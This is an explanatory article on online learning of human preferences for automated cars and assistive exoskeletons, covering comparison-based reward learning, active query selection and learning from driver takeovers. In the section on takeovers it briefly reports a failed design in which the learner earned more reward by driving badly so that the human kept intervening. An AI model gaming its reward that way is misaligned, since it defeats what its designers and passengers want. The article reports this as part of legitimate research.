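# Online learning of human preferences in autonomous driving and assistive exoskeletons

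## What is being learned, from what feedback, and when does the learning count as online?

Automated cars and powered exoskeletons both move a person's body, and two people may want the same machine to move them differently. In an automated car, software called the planner computes how the car should steer, accelerate and brake. A powered exoskeleton is a wearable frame with motors at joints such as the hips or ankles, and its controller sets how much force the motors add and when in each stride they add it. Online learning of preferences means updating a model of what one person likes from feedback received while that person uses the machine, and adjusting the planner or controller to match. The alternative is to train once on stored data and give everybody the same behaviour, or a choice of a few.

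### What designers leave to taste

Physics, traffic rules and safety margins determine part of how a car drives but leave much of it to preference. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Drive My Way* that people differ in how they accelerate, brake, merge, yield and overtake, while existing systems typically offer a few preset modes such as "sport", "comfort" or "eco". In their driving simulations for *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) treated lane choice, speed range, acceleration and distance to the car in front as matters of preference.

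Designers disagree on whether a learner should adjust the weight on safety to suit people's preferences. In *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the learner adjust the weights on speed, smooth acceleration and motion sickness, but they fix the weight on collision risk at one half whatever the passenger prefers. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) have the learner infer the importance of distance to other vehicles from people's answers, just as it does for speed.

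How much of an exoskeleton's behaviour can be left to the wearer's preferences depends on whether the device or the wearer produces the walk. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) used Atalante, a lower-body exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints for people whose legs are impaired. Atalante has to produce the whole walk, and the walk must first of all be stable. Engineers therefore compute a library of stable gaits in advance, and the wearer's preferences guide the choice among them, which vary in step length, speed and width. An exoskeleton for people who walk unaided only adds a push to a stride the wearer is already making. *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a hip exoskeleton whose peak push was the same for everyone, and wearers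 chose the timing of the push's two peaks and two changes of direction.

### Why ask for comparisons

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why writing the trade-offs down by hand goes wrong. Nobody has a ready formula for good driving in a busy city, and a machine that optimises a flawed formula can score well on it without doing what the designer wanted.

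Many passengers can drive, so they could demonstrate to a car how to drive, but demonstrations have limits as feedback. They rarely show exactly why the person acted as they did, and a learner that copies has trouble doing better than the person it copies. People also often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine, as Kaufmann and colleagues note. For example, someone who brakes late when driving may hate late braking as a passenger. The problem is more basic for an exoskeleton, because a person with paralysed legs cannot show Atalante the walk they would like.

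People can score a behaviour without having to demonstrate it, but their scores are unreliable. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, in *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*, observed that people find it hard to say how much reward a manoeuvre deserves, and instead asked them which of two trajectories they preferred. Slade, Atkeson and colleagues (2024), in *On human-in-the-loop optimization of human–robot interaction*, report that people are far more consistent when they compare two recent conditions than when they give absolute scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, make a narrower claim, based on work with video games and simulated robots, that comparisons are easier for people "in some domains". Their raters took three to five seconds per answer on average. Each comparison provides at most one bit of information,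 so a learner needs either many comparisons or well-chosen ones.

Exoskeleton researchers can also use measurements of the wearer's body as feedback. Most of their tuning has aimed to reduce the metabolic energy used in walking, usually estimated from breathing. Schäfer and colleagues describe that signal as slow and noisy, and they add that a wearer may also care about comfort or a feeling of safety. *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023) similarly criticizes tuning methods that take much effort and usually serve a single objective. But in *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans*, the settings that wearers of a hip exoskeleton preferred were not the ones that minimized their energy use, and the researchers concluded that preference may be a poor guide when the goal is to save energy. Tucker and colleagues recorded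 their subjects' energy use in the Atalante exoskeleton but learned nothing from it about preference, since the wearer does not have to put effort into the walking.

Feedback can also take forms other than answers to questions. After a trial in Atalante, the wearer could ask for a longer or shorter step, or for a slightly longer or shorter one. Such a suggestion is called coactive feedback, and the algorithm of Tucker and colleagues treats it as another comparison, in which the suggested step length is preferred to the one just tried. The method of Mo and colleagues asks no questions. It assumes that a monitoring system in the car can score the passenger's emotion, and it treats the trip with the higher average score as the preferred one. So far, the passengers have been simulated with formulas. An intervention, in which the human takes over control, can also be treated as a comparison if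 it is interpreted as a preference for the human's action over the machine's. Converting all these forms of feedback into comparisons allows the same mathematics to be used for each, but each conversion adds an assumption, for instance that a passenger who looks happier on a trip would choose that trip again.

### From features to the probability of an answer

What the learner estimates is a reward function, also called a utility function: a rule that gives each behaviour a number, higher for behaviour the person likes more. The simplest version, which Bıyık and Sadigh use, is a weighted sum:

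R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here φ is a list of features (measured properties of the behaviour), and w is a list of weights for how much each feature counts. In the driving simulator, the features are the distance to the closest lane, the speed, the heading angle and the distance to other vehicles. The designer picks the features and the learner estimates only the weights, so it cannot learn that a passenger dislikes driving beside lorries unless one of the features measures whether the car is beside a lorry.

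People do not answer with perfect consistency, least of all when two trips are nearly as good as each other. The logistic choice model captures this by making the probability of an answer depend on the difference in reward:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(φA − φB)))

If the two trips have equal reward, the formula gives 0.5. A reward difference of 1 in favour of A gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues trace the model to Bradley and Terry's 1952 work and compare it to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often the stronger one wins. Because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random.

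Given a choice model, the learner can infer a passenger's weights from their answers. Suppose there are only two hypotheses about a passenger. Under the first, speed has weight 0.8 and smoothness 0.2; under the second, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. Trip A has features (2, 1) for speed and smoothness, and trip B has (1, 2), so the difference φA − φB is (1, −1). Under the first hypothesis, A is worth 1.8 and B 1.2, a difference of 0.6, and the formula gives a 0.646 chance of the answer "A". Under the second, the difference is −0.6 and the chance is 0.354.

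The learner starts from even odds, and the passenger answers "A". Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance it gave to that answer, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

P(speed-lover | A) = (0.5 × 0.646) / (0.5 × 0.646 + 0.5 × 0.354) ≈ 0.65

A second "A" to a question with the same feature difference raises this probability to about 0.77, and a third to about 0.86. Each "A" multiplies the odds by e^1.2 / e^0.6, or about 1.82, and each "B" divides them by the same factor. The probabilities after the answers so far are the learner's posterior.

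In real systems, as in this small example, the choice of questions limits what the answers can reveal. Since A and B differ by (1, −1), the answers depend only on the weight for speed minus the weight for smoothness. A passenger with weights (0.9, 0.3) would therefore give each answer with the same probability as the speed-lover. Repeating the question would never distinguish the two passengers, and only a question with a different feature difference could.

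The other concerns the scale of the weights. If both sets of weights are multiplied by five, each hypothetical passenger ranks the trips as before, but a single "A" now moves the learner from even odds to a probability of 0.95, because larger weights also mean that the person is assumed to answer more reliably. A learner that assumes people are more consistent than they are will become confident too soon. Bıyık and Sadigh cap the length of the weight vector at one, while Mo and colleagues require the weights to be positive and sum to one. Myers and colleagues use a separate constant, set by hand, for the accuracy of the person's answers.

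In practice, the learner must choose from a continuous range of weights rather than two candidates. The posterior then has no simple formula, so the usual approach is to draw many weight vectors from it at random, with likely weights appearing more often than unlikely ones. Mo and colleagues give the car's planner the average of these samples.

### When a weighted sum is too stiff

A weighted sum makes reward rise or fall steadily with each feature, so no single weight on step length can express the preference of a wearer who likes a step of 13 cm but dislikes both 9 cm and 17 cm. The designer could add the feature "distance from 13 cm", but would have to know the wearer's preferred step length already.

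A Gaussian process models an unknown smooth function f probabilistically, without assuming a fixed formula. For every setting, it gives an estimate of the function's value and the uncertainty of that estimate. A rule called the kernel makes the function smooth by specifying how closely the values at two settings are related. If a wearer prefers 13 cm to 9 cm, the estimate also rises at 12 and 14 cm, while the value at 17 cm remains largely uncertain. Bayesian optimisation uses such a model to search for the best setting. For each trial, it favours settings that look good and settings where the model's estimate is still uncertain, then updates the model with the result. This suits experiments in which every trial takes a person's time. According to Slade and colleagues, the computation becomes hard with about 20 or more parameters, and studies so far on tuning devices from measurements of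 their users have tuned between two and 22.

Tucker and colleagues connect the Gaussian process to people's answers with a probit model. They assume that the value a wearer feels when trying a setting is the true value f plus a random error, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The wearer prefers A if A felt better than B. Two independent errors are in play, so their difference has standard deviation √2σ, which gives

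P(A over B) = Φ[(f(A) − f(B)) / (√2σ)]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. If A is truly better by one σ, the wearer chooses it about 76% of the time, and if it is better by two, about 92%. The probit and logistic curves have nearly the same shape. The larger difference between the two approaches lies in what goes into the curve, a weighted sum in one case and a flexible function in the other. Nor does the choice follow the type of machine: Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, brought Gaussian processes to the learning of reward functions for robots in general.

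### Three time scales that share one word

Researchers use "online" for learning at very different speeds. The fastest takes place during a drive or a walk. Myers and colleagues contrast this with the usual cycle, in which a robot runs its old policy, collects feedback, pauses to train and then starts again. In their driving simulation, a person answers a question mid-drive about two actions the car could take at that moment, such as slowing down or shifting left, and the answer changes the car's behaviour from then on. The car can adapt this quickly because the researchers train it on many different preferences before the drive, so the answers only shift probability among those preferences.

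Learning between trials in one session is slower. A wearer of Atalante walks with one gait for as long as they need to judge it, compares it with the previous gait, and then gets a new one. A session in the main experiment had 20 such trials. Each comparison covers only two trials because users had trouble remembering more at once. Slade and colleagues use "real time" for this kind of loop, in which an algorithm applies settings, measures the outcome and decides what to test next while the device is in use. The procedure of Schäfer and colleagues is harder to classify. Wearers changed the assistance with a remote control as they walked, so the machine adapted during the walk, but the wearers searched for the settings themselves and no algorithm modeled their preferences.

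The slowest updates come between sessions or between batches of episodes. The planner of Mo and colleagues computes a new command every quarter of a second, predicting the passenger's motion sickness as it does so. But the preference weights stay fixed for eight episodes of up to a minute each, so the car can drive for up to eight minutes before it adapts to its passenger. The full run has 32 updates over 256 episodes. Mo and colleagues call the planning online and the weight updates offline.

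Others use "online" more loosely, to mean that feedback arrives while the learner is still in training rather than as a finished set of demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues use it this way when they write of collecting feedback online, as do Kaufmann and colleagues when they make "interactive and online" feedback a criterion for their survey. The person giving the feedback may be a contractor who watches clips a second or two long and will never use the machine.

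The effect of a mistaken answer also depends on when the system updates. If it updates during a drive, the mistake can change the next manoeuvre before anyone can check the new behaviour. If it updates between trials, the wearer can at least report that the last gait was worse. Batch updates leave time to inspect the new weights before the next trip, but they pool answers from many trips as though all of them reflected one fixed preference, an assumption that Mo and colleagues state.

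## How can comparing short drives teach a car a passenger's preferences?

How precisely a passenger's answers pin down their weights depends on the questions, and few passengers would answer hundreds of them. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues presented a method in which the computer creates the questions. It generates two short drives in a simulator, a person says which one is better, and the computer uses the answer to decide which two drives to show next. Later researchers made the method faster and reduced the number of questions. In all of this driving work, people watched a simulated car from outside, on a screen, rather than riding in a car.

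### From two drives to an updated posterior

The driving simulator shows a stretch of road from above, with the car being judged and another vehicle. Each short drive, or trajectory, consists of the car's state and control inputs at every moment. The two drives in a question start from the same state, and the other vehicle moves the same way in both, so they differ only in how the car itself drives. Bıyık and Sadigh give an example in a plain-language account of their work: the viewer sees how a pink car moves and says which of two paths they would rather follow in an orange car.

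The learner keeps only the difference between the two drives' features, ψ = φA − φB. Before the first answer, all weight vectors of length at most one are equally likely, and each answer updates the posterior.

To draw samples from the posterior, Bıyık and Sadigh, who follow the 2017 method here, use an adaptive Metropolis algorithm. It takes a random walk through the space of weight vectors. It always accepts a step to a more probable vector, accepts a step to a less probable one only some of the time, and adjusts its steps to what it has found so far. The vectors it visits serve as the samples, 1,000 of them in the 2018 experiments. To speed up the walk, they replace the logistic formula for the probability of an answer with a simpler one:

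P(answer | w) ≈ min(1, exp(I w·ψ))

Here I is +1 if the person chose A and −1 if they chose B. A weight vector that agrees with the answer keeps all of its probability until the final rescaling. The more strongly a weight vector disagrees, the more probability it loses.

For the two hypothetical passengers with weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) for speed and smoothness, and two trips that differ by (1, −1), the answer "A" leaves the speed-lover's probability unchanged and multiplies the other's by e^−0.6, or about 0.55. Rescaling gives the speed-lover a probability of 0.65, the same as with the logistic formula. In other cases, the shortcut loses some information. Suppose A scores 2 higher than the other trip under one weight vector but only 0.1 higher under another. With the logistic formula, the answer "A" has probabilities of 0.88 and 0.52, so it is evidence for the first vector over the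 second. The shortcut assigns both a value of 1, so the answer does not distinguish them.

### Maximum volume removal

Once the learner has its samples, it looks for the next pair of drives. The rule that Sadigh and colleagues introduced is called maximum volume removal:

max over pairs of drives of min { E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

"Volume" means the total probability spread over the weight vectors before rescaling. If the person answers "A", each vector keeps the fraction P(A | w) of its share and loses the rest, 1 − P(A | w). E is the average of this loss over the samples. The inner minimum takes the smaller of the two answers' average losses, because nobody knows in advance which answer the person will give. The outer maximum is taken over starting states, movements of the other vehicle and two sequences of controls, which gives the pair of drives for which this smaller loss is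 largest.

With the two hypothetical passengers at even odds, either answer to the pair that differs by (1, −1) removes about 23% of the volume, because one passenger always keeps everything and the other always loses 45%. If trip A is instead both faster and smoother, a difference of (1, 1), both passengers would be expected to choose it. Under the shortcut formula, that answer removes nothing, while the unexpected answer, B, removes 63%. The smaller of the two amounts is zero, so the rule rejects this pair in favor of the one that trades speed against smoothness.

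The rule therefore favors questions on which the samples disagree. It gives less weight to how easily a person can answer them, and in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) participants could not tell the two options apart in several of the pairs it chose.

Finding the best series of questions is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. The method therefore picks the best single question each time, without planning ahead. Choosing even one question requires a search over continuous controls. This search uses a quasi-Newton method, which follows the slope of the objective uphill from a starting guess and can stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

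Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on how many extra questions this short-sightedness can require. To remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy, volume removal needs at most ln(1/ε) times as many questions. Since ln(1/0.05) is about 3, it needs no more than 30 questions to remove 95% of what the best strategy removes in 10. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a question removes less volume late in a session than it would have at the start. Because the bound is relative to the best strategy, it doesn't give the number of questions a passenger would have to answer. It also covers only the volume removed, not the quality of the resulting driving.

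Simulations can check whether the learner finds the right weights, because the researchers choose the right weights themselves. They give a simulated user a true weight vector, let it answer the questions, and compute

m = (w_true · ŵ) / (‖w_true‖ ‖ŵ‖)

where ŵ is the average of the learner's samples. This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A score of 1 means that they point the same way and so rank every pair of drives identically. In simulated driving, the learner of Sadigh and colleagues approached the true reward function faster than learners that did not choose their questions actively or did not synthesise new drives for them.

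A better score on this measure does not always mean a better drive. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) points out that different weights can lead to the same optimal behaviour, so a learner can use up questions distinguishing two weight vectors that would make the car drive identically.

Sadigh and colleagues also tested the method on real people, and it learned similar reward functions across participants. In a study a year later, a faster version also learned reward functions that were similar across participants.

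### Ten questions at a time

After every answer, the person waits while the computer solves a new optimisation problem and reruns the random walk. Bıyık and Sadigh measured an average of 79.2 seconds per question in the driving task. At that rate, someone who answers 150 questions waits three hours and 18 minutes.

Their remedy was to generate questions in batches of ten. The computer first samples 500,000 pairs of drives and calculates their feature differences, once for the whole experiment. For each batch, it scores the pairs by how uncertain the person's answer is under the current posterior and keeps the 200 most uncertain. The person answers ten questions drawn from these, and the computer updates the posterior only after the tenth answer. This cut the average time per question to about 5.5 seconds, or less than 14 minutes of waiting for 150 questions.

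Simply choosing the ten questions with the highest scores may produce many near-copies of one question, because similar pairs of drives get similar scores. Once the person has answered one of these, the others add little. The computer can't use that answer to drop the others, because it chooses all ten questions before receiving any answers.

Successive elimination removes near-duplicates from the 200 candidates. The algorithm finds the two candidates whose feature differences are closest together, discards the one with the more predictable answer, and repeats this until ten remain. Suppose two candidates both trade a little distance to the other car for a little more speed, while a third trades lane keeping against a straight heading. The first two are close together, so one of them is soon discarded, while the third has no close neighbour and stays longer. Bıyık and Sadigh also tried sorting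 the candidates into ten clusters and taking the most central member of each, using either all the candidates or only those at the outer edge of the set.

The number of extra questions the batch methods needed depended on the task. In an artificial test system with noisy simulated answers, choosing questions one at a time needed the fewest questions, successive elimination came next on average, and random questions did worst. In the driving simulator, the four batch methods showed no clear difference in performance. In a simulated moon landing and a ball-tossing task, the one-at-a-time method converged poorly, and Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that its search got stuck in local optima. The batch methods avoid that problem because they choose from a fixed sample of drives.

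The theoretical guarantee allows a much larger loss. Successive elimination may need up to b·ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best strategy, where b is the batch size. With batches of ten, the 30 questions of the earlier example become 300. The proof is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that nine of the ten answers in each batch remove no volume. It also assumes that people answer exactly as the choice formula predicts, and it ignores sampling and approximation errors.

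Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that the timing comparison is a little unfair to the older, one-at-a-time method. That method searched the continuous space of controls for each question, while the batch learner chose from drives sampled in advance. They argue that the older method would have been slow even with presampled drives, because it would have had to rerun the random walk after every answer.

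Batches also let several people answer the ten questions in parallel, but only if they share the same preferences or the aim is to learn those of a whole population. This advantage matters less for a personal car, because a passenger who wants the car to learn their own taste has to answer all ten alone.

Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, still choose questions in batches but replace the original scoring rule with mutual information, the amount by which an answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty about the weights. To keep a batch varied, they use a determinantal point process, a probability model that makes sets of similar items unlikely. They describe the 2017 method and one of its successors as "extremely slow".

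### How much did the drivers differ?

Bıyık and Sadigh had ten people each answer 150 questions, which the computer generated by successive elimination. The four driving features were again lane, speed, heading and distance to other vehicles. After about 70 questions, the learned weights produced driving that the researchers considered safe and sensible. In that test, they fixed the speed and let the system optimise only the steering, so the test showed that the car could stay on the road and steer around another vehicle, but not whether it had learned how fast each person wanted to go.

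Most participants' weights were nearly the same. Bıyık and Sadigh attribute this to the task, which mainly captures natural driving behaviour, and note that the similarity agrees with the 2017 results. Of the two participants who stood out, one preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other mistook some collisions for near misses and thought them acceptable if the car kept its speed. The researchers suggest that these two participants' weights may correspond to a more aggressive driving style.

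That reading is possible, but the second participant's answers also fit a simpler one. Someone who sees a near miss where the simulator registers a crash may care about safety as much as anyone but disagree about what happened in the clip. The learner cannot separate the two explanations, because it receives only the choice between A and B. A personal setting would have made the most difference for these two participants, but even after 150 answers the learner's posterior was more uncertain for them than for the rest.

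The same ten people also trained a simulated machine that tosses a ball towards two baskets, and here their preferences differed a great deal. Three preferred the red basket. Others preferred the green one, and some of them would accept the red basket as second best, while others would rather see the ball fly far past it. About 100 answers were enough for the learner to converge reasonably well. Since the learner could detect differences between people in this task, their agreement in the driving task must come from that task itself or from its features. Nearly everybody wants a car to stay in its lane, point forwards and avoid hitting things, so a reward function made up mostly of such features leaves little room for individual preferences.

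A driving study in Bıyık's thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), used a model that also allowed a person's preferences to change. Its participants varied widely in how much they cared about keeping to the centre of the lane and staying away from the edges of the road, but they were very similar on speed and collision avoidance. If that holds more generally, a few questions about position on the road could be more useful than many about collisions, where a designer can guess the answers.

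The 2018 study gives good evidence that an algorithm can learn to drive sensibly from comparisons alone, but much weaker evidence that it can adapt to individuals. To test that, the researchers would have needed to ask each participant to compare a drive based on their own weights with one based on the group's average, without saying which was which. Participants' weights were so similar that most might not have noticed a difference. The researchers designed the study mainly to show that the method works with people.

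The two unusual participants also show the risk of letting people's answers set the weight on safety, as this learner did. The later method of Mo and colleagues does not let answers set that weight.

### Starting from a demonstration

Even with quick questions, a learner that starts with no information about the weights needs many of them to find the right region, after which it can settle the details quickly. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduces DemPref, a method in which the person first demonstrates the desired behaviour. DemPref turns the demonstration into a starting distribution over the weights, then refines it with comparisons chosen by volume removal.

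The starting distribution follows from the assumption that people demonstrate behaviour with a high reward more often than behaviour with a low one:

P(w | demonstration) ∝ exp(β w·Φ)

Φ is the sum of the demonstration's features over the whole drive, and β measures how closely the person's driving matches their own ideal. The learner learns nothing from the demonstration when β = 0 and gives it more weight as β grows.

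In the simulated driving task, one demonstration reduced the number of questions needed by about two thirds. The learner came as close to the true weights after 10 answers with a demonstration as it did after 30 without one. To match 10 answers with a demonstration, the learner without one needed 35 in a simulated moon landing and 20 in a task where a simulated robot arm reaches for a target. With three demonstrations instead of one, the driving learner did better only in the first 10 questions, and the robot arm learner did worse. Palan and colleagues attribute the arm's result to the difficulty of demonstrating with an arm, because several poor demonstrations concentrate the learner's estimate in the wrong region of possible weights.

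These gains came from simulated users whose demonstrations a computer had optimised for the true weights. Human drivers are a harder case, because earlier research that Palan and colleagues cite found that people do not want an automated car to drive as aggressively as they do. In the example of the two hypothetical passengers, someone might drive fast, with features (2, 1), but want a smooth ride as a passenger. The speed-lover's weights give this drive a reward of 1.8, and the smoothness-lover's weights give it 1.2. With β = 5, the demonstration makes the wrong hypothesis e^3, or about 20, times as likely as the right one. Each truthful answer to the question about speed and smoothness divides those odds by 1.82, so the passenger has to give five such answers to return the learner to where it would have started without the demonstration.

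A second version of DemPref guards against another kind of bad start. It includes the demonstration in the next question alongside two new drives, and the person's favourite of the three carries over to the following question. The person ranks all three, which yields more information than naming a favourite. In simulated driving, keeping this option helped most when the demonstration was poor. The learner then got as close to the true weights in ten questions as it did in far more than 25 without the option. With a good demonstration, ten questions achieved about as much as 20 without it.

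Palan and colleagues tested DemPref with 15 people, who trained a physical robot arm to reach for a target while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each participant used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and one that learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants said that the robot trained with comparisons did the task better and that they would rather use that system again. Both results were statistically significant. They did not find the system easier to use, however. Each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate, and several participants complained about the wait. One found it hard to tell what the two movements in a comparison were meant to distinguish.

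No participant trained the robot with comparisons alone, so the study shows that adding comparisons to demonstrations works better than demonstrations alone for an arm that people find difficult to steer. The reduction of 20 questions in driving comes only from tests with simulated users. Most adults can control a car far better than a robot arm with seven joints, so their driving demonstrations are more skilful, but no closer to what they want as passengers.

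In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) proved that a learner gains the most information if it collects demonstrations before it asks questions. This is because a question can target whatever the demonstrations left unclear, while a demonstration does not depend on what the learner already knows. They also added a rule for when to stop asking, which weighs what the next question is expected to teach the learner against drawbacks such as the time it takes the person.

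### The view from above

A viewer watching from above sees the gap between two cars more clearly than a passenger would, but does not feel the car brake or turn. Their answers may therefore put more weight on what is visible from outside, such as position in the lane, and less on how hard the car brakes. In any case, none of the four features measured braking or jerk. The 2017 and 2018 studies did not test whether the same people would give the same answers from the passenger seat.

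Newer methods for robots keep much of this set-up. *CRED* (2026) still represents the reward function as a weighted sum of features. In its user study, participants answered six questions per task about a robot handling objects on a table or navigating terrain, with the proposed movements drawn as arrows over a picture of the scene. The researchers then ran the learned reward functions on physical robots.

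Volume removal searches all the controls that the simulated car can carry out, and some of the resulting drives end in a collision. Bıyık and Sadigh write that the method needs safety constraints before anyone uses it on actual robots. Real traffic would also prevent the controlled comparison that each question depends on. In the simulator, both drives start in the same place and meet the same car, moving the same way. A real car can drive only one of the two, and by the time it could try the other, the traffic would have changed.

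## What can a car learn from a human who answers or takes over during the drive?

A car can learn during a drive by asking the person inside which of two next actions they prefer. It can also learn when the person takes over the controls, because the takeover shows which action they rejected and what they did instead. Neither method requires two versions of the same drive, which a car in real traffic cannot offer.

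### When a question is worth asking

In the highway simulation of Myers and colleagues, the car can move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. Before the drive, a neural network learns to estimate Q(s, a; ω), the total reward that a passenger with preferences ω can expect if the car takes action a in situation s and then drives well for that passenger. During the drive, the car takes the action with the highest average Q under its current posterior over ω. Answers update the posterior through the logistic choice model, with Q in place of the weighted sum of features.

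To decide whether to ask, the car calculates how much better its next action would be, on average, if it had the answer:

value of a question = E_answer[ max_a E(Q | answer) ] − max_a E(Q)

Suppose the car is stuck behind a slower one and can move right to overtake or slow down. An impatient passenger would value these actions at 10 and 6, a patient one at 4 and 8, and each type is equally likely. Without asking, either action is worth 7 on average. If the car asks a question and the answer reliably reveals the passenger's type, it can choose the action worth 10 or the one worth 8, an average of 9, so the question is worth 2. If the answer fits the passenger's preferences only 88% of the time, the question is worth about 1.5. If both types would rather slow down, no answer could change the car's action, so the question is worth nothing. Volume removal, by contrast, favours a question that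 narrows down the weights even if the answer wouldn't change how the car drives.

The formula above follows the paper's written description rather than its printed formula, which takes the maximum inside the average and would give every question a value of zero.

The car asks the most valuable question only if that question's value exceeds a threshold, c. The car in the example would ask if c were 1, but would act on its best guess if c were 3. With a lower threshold, the car interrupts more often but drives with better information. Myers and colleagues tried different values of c to find one that produced the number of questions they wanted.

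The calculation makes two simplifying assumptions. It assumes that the car will ask no more questions on this drive, which is too pessimistic, and that the car will drive from the next moment on as if it knew the passenger's preferences, which is too optimistic. Myers and colleagues argue that the two errors may partly cancel out.

In the main simulation, another neural network with access to the true preferences answered the questions. A car using the method scored higher with fewer questions than both a car that asked at random moments and one that asked whenever it was uncertain about the value of its best action. It kept this advantage when the researchers varied the thresholds to change how many questions the methods asked.

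Myers and colleagues then replaced the network with 22 people, who used a web page. Each participant stated a preferred lane and a preferred speed between 20 and 30 metres per second, then answered questions over five drives with each of the three methods. For participants who cared more about speed than lane, the car's average speed was 7.9% away from the stated preference with Myers and colleagues' method, compared with 14.7% with the uncertainty-based method and 11.3% with random questions. If someone wants to drive at 25 metres per second, those errors are about 2, 3.7 and 2.8 metres per second. For participants who cared more about the lane, the car spent 56% of the time in their preferred lane, compared with 51% and 47% with the other two methods.

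The participants noticed less of a difference. They rated the car's adaptation to their preferences at 5.3 out of 7 with the new method and 5.1 with the uncertainty-based method. They rated the new method significantly higher than the uncertainty-based one only for asking at important moments. The researchers had told them to express consistent preferences, so the study did not test how well the method works for people whose preferences are inconsistent.

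The method assumes that the person answers immediately. Myers and colleagues recognise that this may be unrealistic in city traffic, and suggest predicting useful questions several steps ahead to give people more time to answer.

### From a takeover to a value

In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023) built a system that learns from human takeovers, without a reward function or questions to the person. The person watches a simulated car drive and presses a button to take control. At every step while they drive, the software records both the action they take and the one the machine would have taken.

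A neural network then learns a value Q(s, a) for each action in each situation. For every step of a takeover, training pulls the value of the human's action towards +1 and the value of the machine's action towards −1, by minimising

(Q(s, a_human) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_machine) + 1)²

Steps without a takeover have no such labels. They get their values from temporal-difference learning, a standard technique that ties the value of an action to what follows it:

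Q(s, a) ≈ γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next situation, and γ is a discount factor below one. If γ is 0.9 and the best action in some situation has value 1, the action that leads there gets 0.9 and the action before that gets 0.81. Human approval therefore spreads backwards to situations where nobody took over. The car's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, learns to choose the action with the highest value. When Peng and colleagues switched off the spreading, the share of test drives that reached their destination fell from 86% to 22%.

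The same arithmetic can also raise the value of the mistake that led to a takeover, because a highly valued human action comes right after it. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found that this effect can seriously harm performance in a related method for robot arms, which gives the learner a bonus for each step of a takeover. Larger bonuses made the robot perform worse until the researchers stopped them from spreading to the steps before the takeover.

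Peng and colleagues considered a simpler design that gave human actions a reward of +1. It failed because the learner could collect the most reward by driving badly enough that the human kept taking over.

Two further choices made the method work with people. The learner draws half of each training batch from takeovers, because these become rare as the car improves and would otherwise be far outnumbered by examples of the machine's own driving. In early versions, the car sometimes forgot how to pull away at the start of a drive, although the human had shown it several times. The learner also adds no random variation to the car's actions, because participants found jittery driving exhausting to supervise.

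### One takeover, several predicted situations

A car that makes a mistake is likely to repeat it a moment later, and the human has to correct it again. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) therefore applies each correction to situations the car has not reached yet.

Their software predicts where the car will be over the next second, in ten steps, if it repeats its current action. The person sees the predicted path as a row of dots on the screen and can take over before anything goes wrong. At each step of a takeover, the learner treats the human's action as better than the machine's in the current situation and in the next four predicted ones, which gives five comparisons per correction.

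Training then raises the probability of the human's action relative to the machine's in all five situations. The loss for each comparison has the same logistic form as the choice model for whole drives:

−log σ( β log π(a_human | s̃) − β log π(a_machine | s̃) )

In this formula, s̃ is a current or predicted situation, π(a | s̃) is the probability that the policy takes action a there, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant, 0.1. A second term trains the policy to imitate the human in situations where the human actually took over.

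Applying a human's correction further ahead covers more of the situations the car will meet, but the correction becomes less accurate. If a car drifts towards a parked van and the human steers gently left, the same gentle turn is probably still right a few tenths of a second further into the drift. A full second later, the car might need a sharp turn or hard braking. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learner's performance can fall short of the human's, and the bound includes both effects. In the driving task, applying corrections four steps ahead worked best.

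The predictions can be crude. When Cai and colleagues replaced the simulator's forecast with a simple model of the car's motion that treats all other traffic as stationary, the success rate fell only from 81% to 78%.

### Results with people and with their stand-ins

Both teams used MetaDrive, a driving simulator in which the car must reach a destination through heavy traffic and obstacles. They tested the finished policy on roads it had not seen. Each team recruited five people, aged 20 to 30, with driving licences and experience of video games. Cai and colleagues also ran the experiment with a neural network in place of the human. The network took over whenever the predicted path led to a crash, left the road or was too slow.

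| Method | Who took over | Training steps | Share of steps under takeover | Success on new roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy Value Propagation (Peng and colleagues) | People | 40,000 | 37% | 86% |
| Proxy Value Propagation (Cai and colleagues) | People | 10,000 | 49% | 46% |
| Predictive Preference Learning | People | 10,000 | 29% | 76% |
| Proxy Value Propagation (Cai and colleagues) | Neural network | 10,000 | 25% | 56% |
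| Predictive Preference Learning | Neural network | 6,000 | 20% | 80% |

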